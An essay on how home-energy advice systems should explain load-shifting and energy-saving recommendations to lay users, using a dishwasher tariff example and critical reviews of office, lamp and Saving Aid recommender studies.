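# Explaining AI advice that people must act on: home energy recommendations and automatic control

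## What a person needs to know before acting on a machine's advice

A home energy advice system is a program that examines how a household uses electricity or gas and recommends a change. Much of the advice concerns load shifting, which means moving electricity use to hours when power is cheaper or cleaner. The program can find the best hour for a job, but the advice has no effect unless a person does the job at that hour. That person is usually a lay user, someone with no training in AI or energy systems, who has to decide whether to follow a recommendation without seeing how it was produced. Most of the terms used to discuss this problem come from explainable AI, the research field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people.

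Take a message of the simplest kind: "Run the dishwasher at 2 a.m. instead of 7 p.m." It contains an action and a time. Before complying, which here means actually carrying the action out, a reader needs to know seven things:

- what to do (run the usual load, and on which programme)
- when and how (at 2 a.m., which for most people means setting the delay timer before bed)
- why now (electricity is cheaper at that hour)
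- what they gain (a few pence per cycle)
- what it costs them in comfort or effort (noise, no clean plates until morning, a machine running while everyone sleeps)
- how sure the system is (whether it has the household's tariff on record or has guessed it)
- what happens if they refuse (a slightly higher bill)

An explanation can include a reason, which tells the user what led the system to make the recommendation, such as "Electricity is cheaper for you after midnight." It can also include a benefit statement, which tells the user what they or the environment will gain by following the recommendation, such as "You will save 13p." Designers often supply only one of the two, and for the dishwasher both need qualifying.

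The reason, cheaper electricity at night, applies to only some homes. *Energy price cap unit rates and standing charges*, a page from Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, distinguishes single-rate tariffs, which charge the same price per unit all day, from multi-rate tariffs such as Economy 7, which have a peak and an off-peak price. On a single-rate tariff, running the cycle at 2 a.m. saves nothing, and Merseyside Fire and Rescue Service's *Electrical Fire Safety* notes that most homes do not get cheaper electricity at night.

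EDF's *Standard (Variable), Deemed and Welcome* (2026), a supplier's price list, gives Economy 7 rates of 32.348p per kilowatt-hour (kWh, the unit on the bill) by day and 15.041p by night for London customers who pay by direct debit. The dishwasher in Ideal Home's *I stopped using my dishwasher for a month* uses 0.73 kWh on its eco programme. Running it at night instead of by day therefore saves 0.73 × (32.348 − 15.041), or about 12.6p a cycle. A household that normally uses the same machine's quick programme, at 1.12 kWh, could save the same amount at 7 p.m. by choosing eco. If a household moved from EDF's single rate of 26.595p to Economy 7 for the dishwasher's sake, the higher day rate would cancel the saving from a nightly eco cycle after about 1.5 kWh a day of other daytime use.

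A person also needs to know when their cheap period starts and ends. EDF describes it as seven hours, typically between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.; the local network operator sets the times, and customers can find them on their bill. *Save money using your electrical appliances*, a consumer guide from the British charity Citizens Advice, says the times can also move when the clocks change, for example from midnight–7 a.m. in winter to 1–8 a.m. in summer. The eco programme takes 239 minutes, so a cycle that starts at 2 a.m. ends at 5.59 a.m., which is early enough if the cheap period ends at 7 a.m. but too late if it ends at 5 a.m.

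The most serious drawback for the user is the risk of fire. In *Save money washing up*, Citizens Advice tells readers not to run the dishwasher while they are asleep. Devon and Somerset Fire and Rescue Service, whose crews attend around 115 appliance fires a year, warns that a fire at night may have more time to develop before anyone notices it. Electrical Safety First, a safety charity, is slightly less strict in its *Comment on Reports of Off Peak Energy Pricing* (2022). It advises against unattended overnight running where practically possible, but recognises that people who struggle to pay for energy will feel compelled to do it. Someone who declines the 2 a.m. message on these grounds has understood it. Citizens Advice suggests setting the timer for the morning instead, when people are getting up and the cheap rate still applies, but a four-hour eco programme would then lose much of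 the saving. The same machine's 58-minute programme, started at 6 a.m. in a window that closes at 7, would cost 16.8p, about 7p less than the eco cycle at 7 p.m. and 6p more than the eco cycle at 2 a.m. That may well be the better advice, but a user given only an instruction, with no reasons, could not work it out.

Economy 7 prices are known in advance, but the system may be wrong about whether the household is on that tariff, which seven hours it gets at the cheaper rate, or whether someone needs clean plates at nine in the evening.

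### Why a film recommendation needs less

For the experiments in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020), paid online workers chose a film for a friend about to take a flight and briefly explained the choice in writing. One recommended *Moneyball* because the friend seemed to like feel-good films with likable characters. That is nearly all the friend needs to know, because they already know how to watch a film, will find out within half an hour whether the pick was bad, and can switch it off.

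High stakes are one reason to want more explanation. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, contrast a health professional's need for explanation in a critical decision with a consumer's in choosing the next purchase. Even less money is at stake in the dishwasher cycle than in the film, but the user needs more explanation because they cannot check whether the advice saved them money. A saving of 12.6p is too small to notice. Thirty nightly cycles would take about £3.80 off a bill, and a cold week or a visiting relative could easily add that back. The economist Kelsey Jack, in *Do monthly bills undermine the impact of carbon pricing*, observes that a monthly bill reflects choices the customer made more than a month ago, and that customers can learn little from the total about how much they used or what each unit cost. Astier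 (2019) repeats Kempton and Layne's older comparison with a grocery store that puts no prices on the shelves and sends one statement a month for so many "food units".

*Energy efficiency as a credence good* (Giraudet, 2018) classes energy-saving measures in buildings with car repairs and taxi rides as credence goods, meaning goods whose quality the buyer never fully learns. The paper is about investment in buildings, but the same difficulty applies to advice on when to run a dishwasher. Viewers discover within days that a film recommender is poor, whereas a wrong statement about the benefit of rescheduling the dishwasher can go uncorrected for months. The user therefore has to be able to judge that statement from the explanation before acting.

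### Advice, one-tap approval and automatic control

So far the person has done all the work, but software can take over some of it. The same dishwasher can run under any of three arrangements.

Under *advice*, a recommendation has no effect unless the user carries it out. The phone shows the 2 a.m. message, but the user must load the machine, pick the programme and set the delay. The acceptance rate, which is the share of recommendations to which users say yes, can therefore be much higher than the compliance rate, which is the share they carry out. A person may agree at nine in the evening and forget by eleven.

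Under *one-tap approval*, the user accepts a proposal and the system carries it out. The phone shows "Start the dishwasher at 2 a.m.?", the user taps yes, and the machine starts at two. Someone still has to load it and shut the door, but the user no longer needs instructions for setting the timer. The user does still need to know the reason for the proposal, the gain, the fire risk and how uncertain the advice is. This information has to come before the tap, because a tap takes only a second, while setting a timer by hand at the machine gives the user some time to reconsider.

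*Automatic control* means that the system acts without asking. It starts the loaded machine at an hour it has selected, and the householder may not know until they hear it running. Some systems allow an override, which lets the user reverse an automatic action, for example by stopping the cycle or moving it back to the evening. A benefit statement matters less here because the user doesn't have to be persuaded each night. The user needs to know what the machine did, why it did it, and how to stop it. The fire risk is the same as before, but the people asleep upstairs may not know they are taking it. Any real chance to refuse now comes earlier, when the household switches on the automatic mode, so that is the time to explain what the system will be free to do.

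Research on explanation has dealt mostly with advice. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) begin with software that ranges from supporting a person's decision to deciding alone, but the 217 studies they review concern systems that advise an end user. They expect that future systems will need to let users comment on advice or overrule a decision, with the explanation as a starting point for that control.

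### Faithful, intelligible and post-hoc explanations

An explanation is *intelligible* if its intended reader can understand and use it. It is *faithful* if it matches how the system actually reached its output, and "accurate explanation" below means a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing software, contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Plausibility is similar to intelligibility but not the same, because a householder can fully understand a reason and still not believe it.

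A *post-hoc* explanation is one that a separate method produces after the model's output. *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2023) describes this as a kind of reverse engineering that doesn't require changing the original model or knowing its inner workings. The explanation may not be faithful to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations people have written. It will produce similar explanations, but nothing guarantees that they reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also say that when builders call a model inherently interpretable, that claim has to be tested.

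Suppose the scheduler behind the 2 a.m. message scores each of the day's 48 half-hours using the electricity price, a penalty for noise and an estimate of how likely it is that somebody will want the plates, with weights fitted to months of meter readings, and then picks the lowest score. A fully faithful explanation would give the 48 scores, the weights and the method of fitting them, and almost no householder could do anything with it. "We chose 2 a.m. because there is more wind power at night" is easy to read but false, because wind power was not part of the calculation. "2 a.m. was the cheapest time that would still give you clean plates at breakfast" is also easy to read, and it is roughly right, though it leaves out the noise penalty. Complete faithfulness is probably the wrong thing to ask for. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so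 loses information, and they want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. How much faithfulness a lay user needs is disputed, but *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive people into crediting a model with a rationale it does not have.

Language models can easily produce readable explanations. They often write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but according to *State over Tokens* (2025), that text may set out a valid path to the answer without being the computation the model performed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise says that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate steps that shaped the output. If a chat assistant recommends a 2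 a.m. start and gives a sensible-sounding reason, the user can understand the reason, but nobody has checked whether it reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

An explanation can help users make better decisions even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what its answer was based on. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more often and make better decisions, although none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

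### What explanations are for

Designers add explanations for different purposes, and a message written for one purpose can look quite different from a message written for another. Nunes and Jannach combine two earlier catalogues into a list of nine purposes. Five matter most for home energy, and the dishwasher can illustrate each.

| Purpose | Meaning | A dishwasher message written for it |
|---|---|---|
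| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "We compared the price of each hour tonight with the time your machine needs." |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "These prices come from your supplier's current tariff." |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to accept | "Less than half price tonight. Don't miss it!" |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "This saves 13p if you are on Economy 7. Fire services advise against running it while you sleep." |
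| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | "We assumed you are on Economy 7. Tap here if you are not." |

The other four purposes are satisfaction, efficiency (faster decisions), education and debugging. In 21 of the papers that proposed a tool or technique, Nunes and Jannach found no sentence that indicated any purpose. They also separate transparency from perceived transparency, since users may believe they have seen how a system works when what they have seen does not match how it works. The householder who reads about wind power at night is in that position. The review left out systems that compute a single mathematically optimal answer, and a program that searches for the cheapest half-hour is close to that, so the list of purposes can be applied to home energy more safely than the findings can.

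*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* warns in its abstract that the purposes of an explanation can be incompatible, so anyone evaluating one must state which purpose they are testing. In home energy, the two purposes most likely to conflict are persuading people and helping them make good decisions. Suppose a supplier sends "Less than half price tonight" to two neighbours, one on Economy 7 and one on a single rate, and both run their machines at 2 a.m. The first saves 12.6p, but the second takes on a fire risk and saves nothing. If the supplier had sent the message from the effectiveness row instead, the second neighbour would have had grounds to ignore it, and the first might have decided that 13p was not worth running a machine overnight. Compliance could fall from two households to none, even though both had decided sensibly. A supplier that counts only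 the cycles it has moved out of the evening will prefer the first message. A better test for the user's purposes is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

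## Phone messages asking office workers to switch things off

Sardianos, Varlamis and colleagues (2020) compared fourteen earlier programs that recommend energy savings in *The Emergence of Explainability of Intelligent Systems* and found that none explained its recommendations. They installed their own system in university offices, where it sends workers phone messages proposing to switch off the air conditioning or the lights. A message can include both a reason and a statement of the benefit, and the researchers tested how each affected the share of proposals that workers accepted.

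### How a message comes about

Sensors record movement, temperature, humidity and light, and meters record how much electricity each device draws. Scripts search these readings for what the researchers call micro-moments, such as the user leaving the room or the outdoor air cooling to a temperature the user likes. The system also keeps a summary of the past few weeks to estimate how likely the room is to be occupied at any time of day. A rule combines the readings, this estimate and the user's recent answers to suggestions. When the rule's conditions are met, the system sends a suggestion to the user's phone through the chat app Telegram, with buttons to accept or reject it.

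The system sends a message when the user has left the room with a device still on, or when the user is at the desk but could manage without the device by opening a window or letting in daylight. Each message gives whichever reason applies. This is close to a faithful explanation because it restates a condition of the rule, though it leaves out the role of the user's earlier answers. *Smart fusion of sensor data and human feedback* (2021), a later paper from the same project, used a neural network to predict the right moment for a message, with 93% to 97% accuracy. With that network, "You have left the room" would be a post-hoc explanation, and somebody would have to check whether it matched what the network had done.

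The benefit statement has an ecological version, about energy and carbon dioxide, and an economic version, about money. At first the system picks between them with equal probability. An acceptance counts in favour of the version in that message, a rejection counts against it, and an ignored message changes nothing. This treats each answer as a judgement of the benefit statement, although someone may reject a message about carbon emissions simply because they are hot. After a few warm afternoons, the system could wrongly record that this person cares more about money than about the environment.

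A worker's response also determines when the system repeats a proposal. In the experiment, the system waited an hour after a rejection and then resent the proposal only if the conditions still held. If the worker ignored a proposal, the system resent it after ten minutes and kept resending it for up to an hour.

### The money in the message

In the paper's worked example, Alice, who works in a Greek office, turns on the air conditioning at 9 a.m. on a Friday. At noon the system proposes turning it off. The unit draws 3.2 kW, so in three hours it uses 9.6 kWh, which costs about €1.58 at 16.5 cents per kWh.

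The morning's cooling has already cost €1.58, which Alice cannot recover by tapping "Accept". Tapping it saves only the cost of the hours to come, about 53 cents each. If she would otherwise leave the unit on until 5 p.m., switching it off at noon saves €2.64. The system can also project the cost of a habit over a month or a year. Fifty-two Fridays at €1.58 come to about €82, but that total assumes Alice cools her office every Friday morning, even in January, and accepting one message would not save her that much.

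Alice would not receive the money in any case, because the saving goes to her employer. Sardianos and colleagues note in their introduction that people in offices and schools tend to care less about energy because they do not pay for it directly, yet they describe the economic messages as pointing out a benefit to the user. The ecological version is at least about a benefit that does not depend on who pays the bill. Alice could reasonably disregard the euro figure and still agree that cooling an empty room is pointless.

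### One office week, replayed three times

Eight office workers took part in a simulation of another person's office. The researchers had recorded a working week there and replayed it at high speed, so that five days took 60 to 70 minutes. Participants received the proposals on their phones as if the office were theirs and had 20 seconds to answer each one. Accepting a proposal changed the conditions in the simulated office, so each person saw a somewhat different series of messages. The group went through the week three times, with different messages each time.

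| Messages | What they contained | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Date, time and proposed action | 51% |
| With a benefit statement | The same, plus a figure for money or the environment | 55% |
| With a benefit statement and a reason | All of the above, plus indoor and outdoor conditions, whether the user was in the room, and a sentence giving the reason | 70% |

These averages leave out the messages that participants ignored, about 16.5% of the total. The paper does not report that share for each run. If it was the same in all three, participants accepted about 43%, 46% and 58% of all the messages they received.

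Sardianos and colleagues report the overall gain as 19%, but it is 19 percentage points, a relative increase of about 37%. In their abstract, they credit the gain to the economic and ecological benefit statements, but by their own figures those added only four points. Participants differed so much that the researchers call the results with and without benefit statements comparable. The other 15 points came when the messages also gave reasons. Part of the problem is that the researchers distinguish reasons from benefit statements in their method section but call benefit statements explanations in their conclusion. No run used reasons alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit statements contributed to the 70%.

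The paper also compares benefit statements by the period they covered. Participants accepted 68% of messages that gave the actual figure, 74% of those with a monthly projection and 75% of those with a yearly one. These rates are hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. Every message with a benefit statement came from a run with an average of 55% or 70%, so the combined rate should lie between the two. Even 68%, the lowest of the three rates, would be possible overall only if the 55% run had supplied fewer than one in seven of the messages. A different way of averaging over the eight people might explain some of the gap, but the paper does not discuss it. The evidence for a preference for yearly figures is therefore weak, and the result may only mean that people respond to bigger numbers.

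### What the reasons told people

Participants who received a plain message knew the simulated day and time, say 2 p.m. on a Wednesday, and that the system proposed turning off the air conditioning. They did not know whether they were supposed to be in the room or how warm it was. They accepted 51% of plain messages, about what tossing a coin would produce. The reasons supplied the missing facts, and the researchers write that they included the readings so that participants could put themselves into the situation. A real occupant already knows whether she is at her desk and whether she is hot. Some of the 15-point difference, possibly most of it, probably reflects how little participants knew about a room they were not in.

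Reasons could still help someone in a real office. Alice already knows whether she is in the room, but the reason "You are out of the room" lets her catch a mistake, since a motion sensor can miss a person who is sitting still. "It is cooler outside than inside" may well be new information to her if she has had the window shut all morning. The paper does not report separate acceptance rates for these two kinds of reason.

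The order of the runs is another problem. All participants apparently started with the plain messages and finished with the fullest ones, so by the last run they had already been through the same week twice. The system may also have learned by then which benefit statement each person preferred. With eight people and a fixed order, these influences can't be separated from the effect of the reasons.

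*Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used a sounder design to study phone overuse. The researchers followed 71 young adults for eight weeks with an app meant to interrupt them when they were overusing their phones. In the final four weeks, the type of interruption changed daily, in an order that varied between participants. The same model triggered the interruptions throughout, but they came with reasons only on some days. On those days, participants marked the interruptions as correct 54% more often in relative terms. They also stopped using the app in response 11% more often, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. These responses did not lead to a larger drop in overall use. Visits to the monitored apps fell to 91.7% of their earlier level on days with reasons and to 89.8% on days without, which is not a significant difference.

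When people shop, stating an environmental benefit can influence their choices more than giving a plain environmental reason. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026), 529 people chose among instant coffees or hotels that matched their stated preferences. Half of the options were greener than the rest. When the explanations left out the environment, 51% of people chose a greener option. When the explanations gave a plain reason, such as "because it uses post-consumer recycled packaging", 54% did, which was not a reliable change, although people rated these explanations as more useful than those that left out the environment. When the explanations stated a benefit, for example that choosing the coffee helps to reduce landfill waste, 69% chose a greener option.

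This is the opposite of the office result, most likely because the two groups lacked different information. The shoppers could already see that every option suited them, so they needed a way to choose between nearly equal ones. The participants in the simulated office did not know whether anyone was in the room.

### What a tap measures

When a user taps "Accept", the system of Sardianos and colleagues sends the turn-off signal to the device. The study therefore measured one-tap approval, and only in a simulation, so no real air conditioner was switched off and no one had to sit in a warmer room. Under one-tap approval, acceptance and compliance are nearly the same, because the user has nothing more to do after tapping. They can differ when the message proposes opening a window instead of using the air conditioning, because the system can switch off the unit but the user has to open the window.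 If the user doesn't, the room will warm up and they may well turn the unit on again, but their tap still counts as an acceptance.

Researchers have to check the device or the meter to find out what people did. *Intelligent edge-based recommender system for internet of energy applications* (Sayed, Himeur and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the system, installed in an academic building with smart plugs that measured each appliance's energy use. Its messages still combined a reason with a statement of the benefit. Only three members of the research team tried it, and the paper doesn't report how often they accepted the recommendations.

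Larger studies outside the office have measured compliance. *Driver adherence to recommendations from support systems improves if the systems explain* (2018) bases the finding in its title on 123 people in a driving simulator. A driver has to carry out the advice, so following it counts as compliance. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used meter readings to study 233 students in Beijing dormitories. Students who received only weekly reports of their usage cut their electricity use by 14.1% or 16.0%, depending on the format. Those whose reports also contained specific suggestions and estimated savings cut it by 32.4%. Because this was measured by meter, students could not produce the result just by tapping a button. The suggestions and savings estimates always came together, so the trial cannot show which of them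 mattered.

### Eight people and a real lamp

In *Influencing Participant Behavior Through a Notification-Based Recommendation System* (2018), Reddy, Bushree and colleagues also studied eight participants, but gave each a real dimmable bulb for the four-week study. The system calculated a suitable brightness from the time of day and the local weather. When the bulb was brighter than that, the system could send the message "We recommend you dim your light", which gave no reason and mentioned no benefit.

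Five participants started with a dimmer switch and no advice. In the second phase they received messages and had to dim the lamp by hand, so any dimming in response counted as full compliance. Four of them completed this phase. Average brightness, on a scale up to 255, fell from 157 to 96 for one person, from 252 to 234 for another and from 198 to 184 for a third. It stayed at 254 for the fourth, who never dimmed the lamp.

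The other three participants started under automatic control, where the system dimmed their lamps unless they overrode it. When they moved to one-tap approval on the phone, all three lamps became brighter, and average brightness rose from 178 to 204. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the automatic dimming had been too aggressive. The change of default would also make the lamps brighter, because one-tap approval leaves a lamp bright unless the user agrees to dim it.

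More than 78% of the dimming took place within 20 minutes of a message, so Reddy and colleagues infer that the messages probably caused it. However, participants complained that messages arrived every 30 minutes, and at that rate about 67% of dimming would fall within 20 minutes of a message by chance. The chance figure may be lower, since the system had no need to send messages while the lamp was dim enough, but participants dimmed their lamps only 28 times in the second phase, too few to tell whether the messages caused the dimming.

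The interviews are more informative. Participants commented on both the content and the frequency of the messages, although the researchers had varied neither. One said that the message "didn't really motivate me", and another wanted to know how far to dim the lamp, so even the requested action was unclear. Some found a message every half hour too much. One person, who kept getting messages immediately after switching on the lamp, began to doubt that the system was making a decision at all. A reason such as "It is still light outside" would have answered that doubt. It would also have given someone reading in a dark corner good grounds to refuse, because the system took no account of what people were doing.

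Three of the eight said they had come to prefer dimmer light. They could judge this benefit for themselves as soon as they tried working in dimmer light, unlike a saving on the bill.

### From repeated acceptance to automatic control

Sardianos and colleagues write that the office system can also mark a recommendation for automatic acceptance after a user has accepted it many times, which replaces one-tap approval with automatic control. They describe this step in a single sentence, which doesn't say how many acceptances are needed or mention asking the user first. They do mention the option of getting the user's approval before the system permanently drops a recommendation that the user keeps rejecting.

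Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that sensors and automations could easily carry out many of the recommended actions, but they defend recommendations as a way to let users decide how to save energy. *A Survey of Recommender Systems for Energy Efficiency in Buildings* (Himeur, Alsalemi and colleagues, 2021) also describes energy recommenders as systems that leave the final decision to a human. Giving up that decision matters little for the lights in an empty room, since anyone can correct a wrong guess at the switch. It matters more for air conditioning, because someone who leaves a hot office for ten minutes may want it cool on their return, even if they have accepted every proposal to switch it off that arrived while they were at lunch.

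The number of acceptances is also a poor measure of consent. An ignored proposal returns after ten minutes, so some people will tap "Accept" just to stop the messages. Others may have accepted because of a yearly saving that switching something off once could not achieve. Unlike some later experiments, the study included no deliberately wrong advice, so a user who accepted everything without thinking would look the same as one who considered each proposal and found it sensible.

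As with the automatic dishwasher, the system has to explain the automation before starting it. For example, it could send the message "You have accepted this ten times when the room was empty. Switch off automatically from now on?" Once the automation starts, the system would have to treat overrides as it previously treated rejections. Otherwise, it would keep acting on preferences that may have changed.

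In the lamp study, all three people under automatic control overrode the system several times on most days. Two of them still preferred automatic control to the phone messages. The third preferred the messages because, he said, "I have access to say yes or no."

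## Saving Aid: telling households what their peers do

Each office message was a request for one small action, but many of the larger savings in a home come from one-time jobs, such as insulating a roof, or from habits people keep up for years. Saving Aid, a Dutch website developed by researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology, recommends both kinds of measure. It only gives advice, so someone still has to do the work after a user clicks "I will do this".

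Starke, Willemsen and Snijders (2021), in *Promoting Energy-Efficient Behavior by Depicting Social Norms in a Recommender Interface*, tested the effect of showing website users how many other people already perform a measure. "65% of other customers do this" is not obviously a reason, because it doesn't explain why the system recommended the measure. It also doesn't state a benefit, unlike the office system's figures for money and carbon dioxide. The researchers took the idea from a hotel experiment, in which guests were more inclined to reuse their towels after reading that 75% of guests did so than after reading an appeal to help the environment.

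### How the website picks a measure

Saving Aid uses the Rasch model, which comes from psychological testing and places people and test questions on a single scale. Here the questions are 134 energy-saving measures, and a person "passes" one by doing it at home. Each person has an *attitude*, which is higher the more measures they perform. The word is a little misleading, since the model takes no account of what people think about saving energy. Each measure has a *difficulty*, which is higher the fewer people perform it, whether the obstacle is money, time or the need to work out how. The model relates the two as follows:

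ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude of person n − difficulty of measure i

Here p is the probability that person n performs measure i. The fraction p / (1 − p) gives the odds, and its natural logarithm is called the log-odds. Solving for p gives:

p = e^(attitude − difficulty) / (1 + e^(attitude − difficulty))

When attitude equals difficulty, the difference is 0, the odds are 1 to 1, and p is 50%. When attitude exceeds difficulty by one unit, the odds are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so p is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. The paper's table lists 75%, apparently because of rounding. The model predicts the same p for everyone with the same attitude, so p is also the share of those people expected to perform the measure.

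The difficulty estimates come from an earlier survey in which 555 people each answered yes or no for 13 to 25 of the measures. Washing only full loads of laundry was easiest, at −3.09, and putting up a small wind turbine was hardest, at 6.48. Using a night-time tariff, the measure behind the 2 a.m. dishwasher, is near the middle at 0.07.

The website estimates a new user's attitude from yes-or-no answers about 13 measures, then asks about their home so that it can leave out measures that don't apply. It recommends nine measures with difficulties close to the user's attitude, in order of the energy they save. *Goal setting and signposting in a rasch-based recommender system* (Oonk, Starke and Willemsen, 2025) describes this matching as a trade-off between novelty and feasibility. The user probably already performs a measure if nearly everyone with the same record does, and would probably find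 it too difficult if hardly anyone does.

General lists of tips often include things people already do. In March 2016, 110 people described how they used their appliances for *Understanding Home Energy Saving Recommendations*, a University of San Francisco study. Of these, 102 already covered their food before putting it in the fridge, so the popular tip to do so could not save them any energy.

### One measure, three percentages

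Saving Aid can report a measure's popularity among three groups: everyone (the *Global* percentage), people with the same attitude as the user (*Similar*), and people whose attitude is one unit stronger than the user's (*Experienced*). The table applies the formula to a user with an attitude of 1. Its third column gives the share among people with an attitude of 0, which should be close to the Global percentage.

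| Measure | Difficulty | People at 0 | People like the user (1) | More experienced people (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a night-time tariff | 0.07 | 48% | 72% | 87% |
| Install low-flow showerheads | 0.36 | 41% | 65% | 84% |
| Install solar panels | 1.49 | 18% | 38% | 62% |
| Install radiator reflectors | 2.03 | 12% | 26% | 49% |

Starke and colleagues use solar panels to explain the method's appeal. Only 13% of Dutch households had them, and telling users this would hardly encourage anyone to buy some. Among people who do more to save energy than the user, the share is 62%. By changing the comparison group, the website can truthfully present an unpopular measure as a majority choice.

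Changing the group raises every percentage in a user's list but can't change their order. Solar panels rank third of the four in every column, behind showerheads and the night-time tariff. A Saving Aid user sees nine percentages together and can compare them, unlike a hotel guest, who sees one percentage about one action.

The percentages are accurate only if the model and the wording are. In the experiment, the messages referred to "other customers" of an energy supplier, but the figures came from the earlier survey. When Starke and colleagues re-estimated the scale from the customers' own answers, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.82, so most measures stayed in roughly the same place on the scale. But the difficulty of central heating controls with separate zones and thermostats fell from 3.33 to −2.95, because everyone in the new group owned a smart thermostat. For a person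 with an attitude of 0, this raises the predicted share from 3% to 95%.

The Experienced message referred to "customers who perform more measures than you", but its percentage applied to people whose attitudes were exactly one unit stronger than the user's. Attitudes in the study had a standard deviation of 0.79. If they followed a bell curve, people above an average user would be only about 0.6 units stronger on average, and the percentage for a measure matched to that user would be about 65%, not 73%.

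### What 207 thermostat owners chose

The participants were 207 smart-thermostat owners from a customer panel run by the Dutch supplier Eneco. They were 87% male, with an average age of 53.5. The paper describes the panel as mostly homeowners but also reports that only 26.6% owned their home, which matters for advice about roofs and walls.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the website. Three versions each showed a different percentage beside each measure (Global, Similar or Experienced). The baseline version showed a savings score from 0 to 100, where 100 was the largest kWh saving in that user's list. In every version, users could hover over a measure to see its savings in euros, investment cost, payback period and effort. They could choose as many measures as they liked.

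The percentages did not lead people to choose more measures. The odds of choosing any given measure were 0.83 times the baseline odds with Global percentages, 1.17 times with Similar and 1.02 times with Experienced, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The chosen measures saved an average of 193 kWh each in the three peer versions and 401 kWh in the baseline, but savings varied so widely that this difference was not significant either.

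The percentages did seem to affect which measures people picked. Starke and colleagues compared the influence of a higher percentage with that of a higher savings score, which had no detectable influence. The odds ratio for this comparison was 3.80 for Global percentages and 2.99 for Experienced ones, both significant, and 2.26 for Similar ones, which was not significant. These ratios are easy to overrate because they seem to describe a rise from 0 to 100%. If so, ten more points on a Global percentage would raise a measure's chance of being chosen from 24% to about 26%.

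The researchers had expected a majority to be persuasive, but the proportion of measures that users chose didn't jump at 50%. Users chose about 7% of the measures with percentages below 20% and 23% of those just above. The proportion then stayed nearly level until about 60%, where it rose from 24% to 29%. Some of this pattern may be unrelated to the message, because the measures with the lowest percentages are also the hardest.

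That link between percentage and difficulty also casts doubt on Starke and colleagues' conclusion that peer percentages led people to choose more challenging measures. Their evidence is that attitude minus difficulty was larger than in the baseline for the measures chosen in the Global version (by 0.29) and the Similar version (by 0.22). By the Rasch formula, however, a larger difference means an easier measure. Either the quantity is mislabelled or the conclusion is backwards. The second seems likelier to me, since people who prefer high percentages will end up with easier measures.

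In one result, high Experienced percentages did appear to make people more likely to pick measures that take a lot of effort, but the estimate is very imprecise, with an odds ratio of 12.52 and a standard error of 14.93.

Users of the Global and Similar versions rated their recommendations as more feasible than baseline users did, and people who found the recommendations feasible were more satisfied with their choices. The Experienced version showed the highest percentages but did not raise feasibility ratings. Starke and colleagues suggest that people reason "similar others are doing it, therefore I can do this too", and comparing users with people who do more than they do gives them less reason to think so.

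### From choosing a measure to doing it

The experiment ended with the clicks and a questionnaire, so it measured whether people accepted the advice, not whether they followed it. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have clicked "I will do this" for things they already did, such as turning off the lights. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Effective user interface designs to increase energy-efficient behavior* (2017), included follow-up surveys four weeks later. These suggested that matching advice to what a household can manage helps people change their behaviour, but that finding is about which measures to recommend, not peer percentages.

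Participants in a study by Oonk and colleagues reported completing far fewer measures than they had chosen. The 202 participants chose an average of 7.5 measures, worth 3,057 kWh a year. Four weeks later, 160 of them reported completing an average of 2.1, worth about 315 kWh. Part of the gap is due to confusion, since 33 people clicked a button for every measure, probably because they thought they had to. Four weeks is also too short for most insulation work, and only 23% of participants owned their home.

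The same study varied the unit in which the website expressed savings. People who saw kilograms of carbon dioxide chose measures that would save an average of 1,782 kWh, about half as much as those who saw kWh (3,652) or euros (3,620). After four weeks, the reported savings were 347 kWh in the carbon dioxide group, 334 in the kWh group and 268 in the euro group, with no significant difference between them. Judged only by what people chose on the website, the carbon dioxide figures would have seemed less effective.

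In *Using Explanations as Energy-Saving Frames* (2021), Starke, Willemsen and Snijders also tried to make the savings figure more useful, giving 258 people either a kWh savings score or a "Smart Savings Score" that combined savings with effort. They found that framing could make users give more weight to kWh savings without making them rate the system worse. Households need to know both the savings and the effort, but someone with a bad back can't tell from a combined score whether a high number means a large saving or an easy job. Oonk and colleagues reviewed the smart scores, peer percentages and other nudges tried with this kind of system, and write that these nudges affected which measures people chose but did not lead to higher savings.

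### Explanation or sales technique

The Similar percentage comes closest to explaining why the website recommends a measure. It is the p in the Rasch formula, which the website uses to select measures. The Global and Experienced percentages play no direct part in the selection. The website recommends only measures with p between 18% and about 75%, and aims for those near the user's own level, where p is 50%. A measure at 75% is at the edge of the range because the user may well be doing it already. A user who reads "75% of customers like you do this" would therefore be wrong to conclude that the website recommended the measure because it is so common. A more faithful reason would be "About half of the households that do as much as yours already do this, so it is probably within your reach and may be new to you."

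The percentage of peers who have taken a measure can be useful even when it isn't the reason for recommending it. Starke and colleagues mention people who put off saving energy because they believe they are the only ones making the effort. A true figure corrects that belief. A high figure is also some evidence that the measure is feasible, since a household can probably do what most comparable households have done.

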